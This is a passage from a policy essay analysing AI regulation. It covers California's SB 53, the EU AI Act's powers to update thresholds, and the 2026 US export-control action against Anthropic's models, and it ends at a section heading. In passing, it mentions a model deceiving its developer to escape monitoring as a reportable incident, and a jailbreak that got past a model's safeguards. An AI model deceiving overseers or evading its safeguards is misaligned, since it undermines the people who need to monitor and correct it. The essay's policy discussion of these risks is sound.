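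SB 53 also requires developers to report fewer warning signs than a law based on the case for evidence might. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe follows. As an exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Developers can keep most near misses private, although these events are the most likely to show that a danger is growing.

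SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused in one of a few listed ways. Dropping SB 1047's open-ended clause makes the duty clearer, but SB 53 does not require developers to plan for unlisted kinds of disaster. Some business groups still wanted the bill to require less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

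### Ten years without state laws

Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* observes that the experts' findings appeared while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives had passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, with exceptions for general laws that treat AI like anything else. It could therefore have prevented California from enforcing laws based on the experts' findings. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

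Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies and help China. The claim about burden had some basis, since state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. The argument does not depend on any view of predictability, and it would equally support a single strict federal law. But the moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

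One argument for the moratorium was that legislators did not yet understand AI and should watch it develop before regulating it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, had proposed such a "learning period" in 2024. Congress created one for commercial spaceflight in 2004 by restricting federal rules on passenger safety, but it allowed regulators to act after a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The AI moratorium had no such exception, so a state that learned something alarming in the second year could not have enforced a new AI law until the eleventh, unless Congress changed the moratorium.

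A ten-year moratorium on state AI rules would itself be a policy set early, under the same uncertainty as the rules it blocks. People who support it because AI is unpredictable are still predicting that states will not need new powers for a decade. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, the slower of AISI's two rates, it will double 15 times in ten years, growing by a factor of about 33,000. That extrapolation is too long to trust, which is a reason not to fix any policy for ten years. Amodei made a similar objection in June 2025, when he called the moratorium too blunt for a technology changing so fast.

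Bommasani and colleagues recount that weak federal tobacco regulation overrode stronger state efforts to warn smokers. A national rule can therefore keep a mistake in place across the country, while state rules let people compare results. But a large state's mistake can also spread, because companies rarely build a separate model for California.

### Permissionless innovation

Thierer gave the fullest defence of leaving unpredictable technology alone in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, and that the best outcomes will never happen if governments base policy on the worst ones.

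Thierer's position is more careful than its critics sometimes suggest. He thinks nobody can know what the benefits will be until experiments reveal them, so a regulator who blocks an experiment cannot see what society has lost. Like the case for resilience, his argument works best when people can correct mistakes afterwards, as they could with most websites, his model of success. When they cannot, society would have to rely entirely on the exception for serious harm, which puts the burden of proof on the people with the least access to the evidence.

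The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has large holdings in AI companies, predicts in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI will give every child an infinitely patient tutor, speed up economic growth and expand science and medicine. He dismisses the fear that AI might kill everyone as unscientific, and asks what hypothesis its believers could test. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that slowing AI will cause deaths and compares preventing life-saving AI to murder.

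Effective accelerationism is an online movement that Andreessen has endorsed. Its founders argue that civilisation is too complex for anyone to steer, so people should trust markets and competition to adapt. Yet they are confident that this process leads to more intelligence and greater energy use. If the system is too complex to steer, it is hard to see how they can know that this outcome is good for people.

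### Are benefits easier to predict than harms?

Andreessen is inconsistent in asking for a testable hypothesis about catastrophe while giving no date or measurement that would refute his own forecasts of abundance. His estimate of lives lost to delay also depends on predicting which treatments AI will discover, how soon, and whether patients will get them.

In his veto message, Newsom also held benefits and dangers to different standards of evidence, though less starkly. He stated as fact that innovation "fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but wanted empirical proof before accepting a remedy for the dangers. Thierer is more consistent, because he treats both benefits and harms as unknown and then argues about which policy should be the default.

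Supporters of SB 1047 warned about AI's dangers without dismissing its benefits. The legislature found that AI "has the potential" to bring a wide range of benefits and "may also have the potential" to create new threats, wording that is slightly more cautious about the harms. In the letter quoted by the Assembly committee, employees acknowledged that AI could bring "unprecedented benefits". Even MIRI, which forecasts extinction with great confidence, does not deny that a superintelligence with the right goals could be enormously useful. Sceptics who think AI is mostly hype are more likely to doubt the benefits, but many of them also doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

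Opponents of SB 1047 were sure that it would hinder innovation, but a slowdown caused by the bill was as hypothetical as a disaster caused by AI. Wiener was equally sure that the bill was a light-touch measure, even though nobody had ever tried to comply with it. Because the bill was vetoed, neither forecast can be checked. Companies in California kept releasing powerful models during the first year of SB 53, but this is only weak evidence about SB 1047 because SB 53 imposed much lighter duties.

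A speaker can in good faith be more confident about AI's benefits than its risks, or the reverse. Some benefits, such as faster programming, already have a record, while catastrophes don't, and extending a record is safer than predicting something new. On the other hand, a large benefit usually depends on slow adoption by many institutions, which an attack does not require. A speaker who is more confident about one side should be able to give a reason like these.

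### State and federal law in late 2026

Federal efforts to override the states continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals offer something in return for limiting state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have made large developers disclose and address catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Barring them for three years is a much smaller risk than barring them for ten, since at AISI's slower rate three years covers 4.5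 doublings, or a factor of about 23. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act followed in July and also includes independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's aim of keeping pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". In September, senators were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also centred on a duty of care, so senators were now considering a version of that idea as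 part of a deal that would remove California's power to regulate.

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force. California was also using its courts. On 15 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court will have to judge those precautions after the incidents, as one did with Morris and his program.

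SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If Congress overrides the law early in 2027, it will have at most one of those summaries to consider.

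## The EU AI Act's powers to change its own rules

California's SB 53 lets a state agency recommend a new computing threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change a similar threshold itself. Delegating this power is one way to prepare for surprise, because legislators do not have to foresee a danger if an agency can add it to the rules once it appears.

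By late 2026 the Commission had made little use of this authority and had changed neither the threshold nor the list of high-risk uses. The first amendments to the Act came from an ordinary law, which mainly postponed or reduced companies' duties.

### What the Commission can change

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must amend this threshold, or add benchmarks to it, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission itself decides when a change is necessary.

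According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools, and the Commission can amend them.

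The Act also regulates AI by its use. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use within these areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use that is no longer high-risk if this doesn't reduce people's overall protection. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must pass a new law to add a ninth area or ban a practice.

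The Commission changes the threshold, the criteria and the list of uses through "delegated acts". Under *Article 97*, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can reject the act but not rewrite it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* gives the Commission these powers for five years from August 2024, and activeMind.legal's *Article 97* adds that the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Neither body can veto the designation of a single model, because that is a decision, not a delegated act.

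The Act also schedules reviews, listed on the European Commission's *Article 112* page. The Commission must reconsider the high-risk uses and the banned practices every year, the eight areas by August 2028, and the whole Act by August 2029.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 60% of the threshold, and releases it in the EU. A month later, security researchers discover that the model can take over water utilities' control systems.

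Staying below the threshold does not automatically exempt the company. If its own tests showed high-impact capabilities, it should have notified the Commission within two weeks. But a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, not if it is dangerous. The company could therefore argue that its model doesn't qualify, because it is good at attacking water utilities but mediocre at everything else.

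The Commission may therefore have to learn of the danger from someone else. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes complaint and whistleblower tools at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The scientific panel can also send its alert, which under *Article 90* must describe the facts and give reasons. These channels do not guarantee early notice. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August 2026 that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

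Once the Commission knows about a model, it can designate it as posing systemic risk without waiting for a vote. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers the Commission has held since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to the model, require the company to reduce the risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which could delay action in an emergency. The company must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider the designation.

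| Step | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | The company | Two weeks, if it knows the model qualifies |
| Designate this model | The Commission | No fixed period, and no veto |
| Restrict or recall it | The Commission | No fixed period |
| Lower the threshold for all models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts the change |
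| Ban a practice | Parliament and the Council | About eight months for the 2026 amendments, from proposal to entry into force |

The Commission can act fastest against a single model, and takes longer to cover similar models through a delegated act. At the faster of AISI's two rates, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become 2.4 times as long in six months. A delegated act is still much quicker than the original Act, which took three years from the Commission's proposal to publication.

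Delegation mostly speeds up deciding what to do, which is one of the four steps that determine the chance of timely warning (q). If the other three steps each have a 90% chance of happening in time, raising the chance of a timely decision from 50% to 90% raises q from 0.36 to 0.66. But if the AI Office has only an even chance of noticing the danger, q cannot exceed 0.5 however fast it decides. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began.

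### The first yearly review

The European Commission published the first yearly review in May 2026 as its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The review left the list of high-risk uses unchanged. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, so its newest incident data were almost a year old at publication. It set aside purely hypothetical incidents and required a "demonstrable and comparable risk" before adding a use.

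There were good reasons for restraint. The rules for high-risk uses did not yet apply, so nobody knew how well they worked, and each addition to the list imposes costs on companies. But with this standard of evidence, a power meant to deal with new dangers will mostly be used after harm has happened.

One national government asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission found that most of them did not fit any listed use, and decided to monitor them. Another suggestion was to ban AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, and again promised to monitor it. Such a ban might have missed Mythos Preview, the most important case, because it would have depended on what developers intend, and Anthropic did not train the model for security work.

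The computing threshold has not changed either, and in late November the official text still gave 10²⁵. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year but ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. The Commission has started to use its enforcement powers, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

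### What the digital omnibus changed

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Act's first formal amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council made them by passing an ordinary law, the digital omnibus. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports a one-year delay, to 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

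The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays as a practical reason for the amendments. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise those companies. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, according to Yicai.

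Industry also wanted the delay. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, which gained from the delay, welcomed it. Their approval does not show that lobbying caused the postponement, because there was a separate reason to postpone: companies cannot follow unfinished standards. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most to the largest AI developers, began on schedule.

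The omnibus does show that evidence of compliance costs can change the law quickly. Companies have the staff to document these costs, and they sent 150 of the 547 responses to the Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI, while civil society organisations sent 56. Nobody can document a disaster that has not happened yet, so a legislature that responds only to well-documented problems will tend to loosen rules sooner than it tightens them, even if every official acts in good faith.

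Several other amendments also lightened companies' duties. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas previously they had to ensure that it was sufficient. The Commission also gained a new delegated power, which it must use by 2 August 2027 to limit duties for AI in products where other EU laws already protect people equally well (amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The original power to update the computing threshold has no deadline.

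The omnibus tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had concluded in its review that the existing bans did not cover these systems. The ban is the EU's clearest adaptation to a harm that the original Act missed, and it required a new law because the Commission cannot add bans itself.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is dissatisfied for the opposite reason from safety advocates. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. If that is right, the same dispute will return before December 2027. A postponement helps the law adapt only if somebody uses the time to finish the standards or reconsider the duties.

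### Which way should the threshold move?

Legislators chose the 10²⁵ threshold because computing power had been a fair guide to what models could do, so it relies on a trend even though it looks like a precaution against unknown dangers. To keep it up to date, the Commission has to decide what the threshold is for. Of the two obvious answers, one favours raising it and the other favours lowering it.

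Suppose its purpose is to pick out the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year, the threshold after t years should be

T = 10²⁵ × gᵗ

Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. Kolt and colleagues report that training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If the threshold rose at that rate for two and a half years, it would reach between 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶.

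Now suppose the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. Better methods let developers reach that level with less computing power. If efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei told the Senate in 2023, the threshold should be

T = 10²⁵ / 2ᵗ

After two and a half years, the second threshold would be about 1.8 × 10²⁴, at least 180 times lower than the first. It would cover the water-utility model, which at 6 × 10²⁴ is far below the first threshold.

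The European Commission says the threshold should continue "to single out the most advanced models", which implies raising it. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the current threshold of 10²⁵ within months, and a higher one would spare many ordinary models from duties meant for a few. It would also leave a small office to designate more of the dangerous models case by case. The Commission says it could introduce additional thresholds, so it could raise the general one and add a test of particular skills, such as hacking, for models of any size.

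### Rules for black swans and complex systems

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) criticised the proposed Act for concentrating on immediate risks such as biased decisions. The final Act partly addresses this criticism. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. Kolt's five principles for regulating unforeseen dangers are still a useful standard for judging the final Act.

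Anticipation means looking for large risks before they materialise. The scientific panel could do this, but the yearly review left hypothetical incidents out of its analysis. Diversification means using several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. The Act combines a computing threshold, benchmarks and designation, but the Commission is responsible for updating the threshold, adding benchmarks and designating models. If the Commission is short of staff or reluctant to act, all three safeguards could fail at once.

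Scalability means that the response can grow with the problem, which is doubtful when 36 people evaluate the models. For experimentation, the Act provides "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI systems under supervision. The Commission expects to learn about gaps in the rules from them. Recalibrating risk means giving more weight to the worst outcomes. The duty to reduce systemic risks does this to some extent. The test for adding a high-risk use also includes the severity of a possible harm, but alongside its likelihood, so an unlikely catastrophe could still get little weight.

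In their later paper, Kolt and colleagues draw on the study of complex systems, in which many connected parts interact and small failures can spread. For example, a power cut can disable the internet, and the loss of the internet can cause further power cuts. They conclude that institutions should change their rules as new information arrives while keeping the same overall goals. They borrow this idea, called adaptive governance, from environmental policy. Because manual checks may be too slow for AI, they think regulators may also have to rely on automated oversight, despite its risks.

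They object that the Act defines systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which seems to exclude the surprises that an adaptive law should cover. The problem may be smaller if European courts read "foreseeable" as broadly as American negligence law does. An attack on water utilities would then qualify even if its method was new, though a kind of harm that nobody had imagined still would not.

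Kolt and colleagues also observe that the Act does not specify what information would lead the EU to change the list of high-risk uses. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules cannot cover every contingency. But without a stated trigger, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has left a rule alone because the evidence for changing it is weak or because it has not looked at the evidence. The Commission could publish examples of evidence that would normally lead it to act, while keeping the freedom to act on other grounds.

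### Democratic control, legal certainty and capture

Deciding which companies must follow strict rules is political as well as technical, and critics can reasonably ask why unelected officials should do it. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but it takes effect if they do nothing, and busy legislators may not study a change to a technical annex. The objection is strongest for designation, which neither body can veto. But a designation applies general criteria to one company, as agencies and courts routinely do, and the legislature has kept the more far-reaching choices, such as what to ban, for itself.

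Flexible rules also make it harder for companies to know which obligations will apply to them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible legal category that stands in for what regulators do not know about the models. A start-up with a model below the threshold cannot know whether the Commission will designate the model after release. A fixed threshold would give the start-up certainty but leave the public exposed to the dangerous model in the example. Publishing criteria and giving reasons for each designation would reduce the uncertainty without removing the Commission's power to designate.

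When an agency can change its rules, companies have a reason to lobby it every year, often on technical questions that few outsiders follow. The AI Office also depends on developers for much of its information, and it is in regular contact with them because it prefers dialogue. Regulatory capture could develop under these conditions, though they don't show that it has. Slow or gentle enforcement could have other causes, including a lack of staff. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism in the autumn over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

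Letting only the legislature change the rules would not prevent lobbying, since companies lobby legislators too. Parliament and the Council passed the omnibus, which gave industry much of what it wanted.

### Do regulators gain from talk of surprise?

Regulators have a motive to stress how unpredictable AI is, because legislators have a reason to give an agency broad powers and few instructions if nobody can foresee the next danger. The Commission, for example, calls the Act "flexible and future-proof" and able to adapt to "emerging risks".

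The omnibus negotiations provide some evidence that the Commission wants discretion. It proposed that the high-risk rules start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. This would have let the Commission influence when the rules began. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports that the legislators chose a fixed timetable instead. But the Commission made the proposal because standards were delayed, not because of unexpected developments in AI, and tying a rule to the standards it depends on is sensible in itself.

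The Commission's record since 2024 does not fit well with the suspicion that it uses surprise to gain power. An agency doing so would probably stress hypothetical dangers when deciding what to regulate, but the Commission excluded them from its analysis. It also has not changed the threshold or the list of high-risk uses. This evidence is not conclusive, because an unused power still gives an agency influence over companies that fear it, and the record does not show what officials privately want.

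The Commission's choices are at least as consistent with a different bias. It cites unpredictability to explain why the Act must be adaptable, then asks for evidence of harm before adapting it. Each position is defensible alone, but together they mean that the Commission may leave its power to respond to surprises unused until after the first serious one.

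## The United States' review of frontier models in 2026

The European Commission has wide powers over AI models but has used few of them. In June 2026, by contrast, a US administration that opposed AI licensing used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, then persuaded OpenAI to limit a release.

### From deregulation to a voluntary review

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes his later policies, including the AI Action Plan of July 2025, as consistently resisting anything that might slow AI development.

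Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and U.S. policy began to change within weeks. In early May the Commerce Department reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change of approach. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May that would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models up to 90 days before release. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), he postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

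The version he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reduced the period to 30 days. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government early access and help it select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get the model early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as many summaries say, so the public could wait longer.

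Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, and called such oversight "government overreach" in a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding.

Commentators disagreed about what the order would lead to. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found "little appetite to regulate" in it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the review was worthwhile but regretted that it was voluntary. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the review was really an involuntary licensing system.

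### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

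Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

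Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other researchers could have checked its comparison with GPT-5.5 if officials had published their evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision to Congress in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to the department's testing centre, CAISI, as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not explain what the evaluation had found.

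On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on the day of the partial return it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the intelligence company Stratfor. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, 12 days later.

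### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. If so, the review leaves out open models, which are the hardest to withdraw. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

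At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new official name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, the accord relies on companies to police themselves, and the pressure to delay a release comes from elsewhere.

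The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In September the government released 132 pages, which contained very little information, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, as The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, the last from 17 September. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal deliberations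 as reasons for withholding them.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. No single step created a licence, he writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so Conner doubts that it felt free to refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

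Conner says the export controls starkly contradict the June order. They do contradict its spirit, but section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Trump's promise not to create a licence therefore did not prevent his Commerce Secretary from requiring one under an existing power.

Kessler gave Conner's argument its best support. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary review backed by that warning works much like a requirement for any company that can't go three weeks without its main product.

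The case is less certain after July. The messages about trusted partners show that officials were still approving early users in September, but not that they were deciding whether the public gets a model. The framework might contain a real right to refuse. Outsiders can't check whether it does, which is also a reason not to accept the administration's assurance that the process is voluntary.

Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, praised the order for addressing national security without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's writer went further in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 limits, and said that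 events had proved the earlier prediction correct. The predicted outcome did occur, but the government brought it about through export law, not the order.

### Was the danger a surprise?

The June order refers to "new national security considerations" but does not claim they were unforeseeable. Lutnick's stated reason, that foreign militaries might use American technology, is one of the oldest reasons for export controls. These documents contain neither a forecast nor an argument from surprise, although the speed and secrecy of the response would be easier to defend if nobody could have anticipated the danger.

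This kind of danger was not surprising. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Trump revoked, defined the models that concerned the government partly by whether they could automatically find and exploit software flaws, and it required their developers to report safety test results. AISI's measurements had also shown hacking skill growing for months before Mythos Preview appeared, though they did not indicate how large its jump would be.

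Officials also had warning of the narrower problem that apparently led to the June letter. Anthropic says it warned when it released Fable 5 that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. It also says the US government helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the government's actions an overreaction to predictable concerns. According to PYMNTS, he said officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but the 2023 order supports his view that this kind of danger was predictable, though not that its timing was.

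A government that ignored a forecast may still have to act fast when the forecast comes true, because poor preparation does not reduce the danger. Foreseeability matters more for how long officials may keep improvising. If surprise justified emergency power indefinitely, a government would gain authority by failing to prepare. An unexpected jump in ability could excuse a confidential letter in June, but it is a weak excuse for withholding the rules in late October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, officials had had time to write public rules and ask Congress for clear authority.

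### Improvised and prepared powers

The improvised power was fast. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled the models at once. Kessler said that such a letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. But a statute that allows temporary orders can be just as fast, and the European Commission can already designate a single model without a vote. Conner, who concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, wants Congress to create a temporary power with disclosure and court review.

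A quick order is useful only if officials can tell which models need one. If a government without enough experts has a 60% chance of detecting a danger and a 60% chance of understanding it, the chance of timely warning (q) is 0.36, even if such a letter makes the decision and the intervention certain. Inexperienced evaluators can also raise false alarms, which could needlessly take a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

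The legal basis was weak. Congress had authorised the Commerce Department to control exports, and the department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether that power extends to a chatbot. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few listed countries, yet it covered nearly every foreigner. For foreigners inside the United States, the department would have to show that answering their questions "releases" the model's technology to them. But users never see the weights or the code, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). The essay disputes this argument because the same rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as a release,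 even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Export law is also poorly suited to the danger because it targets foreigners, and an American criminal can misuse a hacking model too. The June letter protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. A company that checked passports could have kept selling to Americans. A power that Congress designed for dangerous models could cover all users, and companies would know in advance what could trigger it.

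Some of the secrecy may be justified, because if officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would learn which skills the government fears most. This argument supports keeping the benchmark secret, as the order does by classifying it. It less clearly supports withholding the framework, which the order does not classify, or the legal reasoning, which appears only in a draft from May, according to the government's list. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic, which had proposed that the government be able to block unsafe models, objected that this process was not "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

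Secrecy also allows political favouritism. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's military work, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Conner imagines officials giving an early model to the Republicans but not the Democrats before an election, or delaying a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The government also restricted OpenAI's model, which is some evidence against a simple vendetta against Anthropic.

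Public criteria would let a company that officials had refused compare its case with a rival's and challenge any difference in court, though they would not stop favouritism. Anthropic could not make that comparison in June, and the companies that were not in the August meeting do not know what standard they would have to meet.

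## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: one event, several readings

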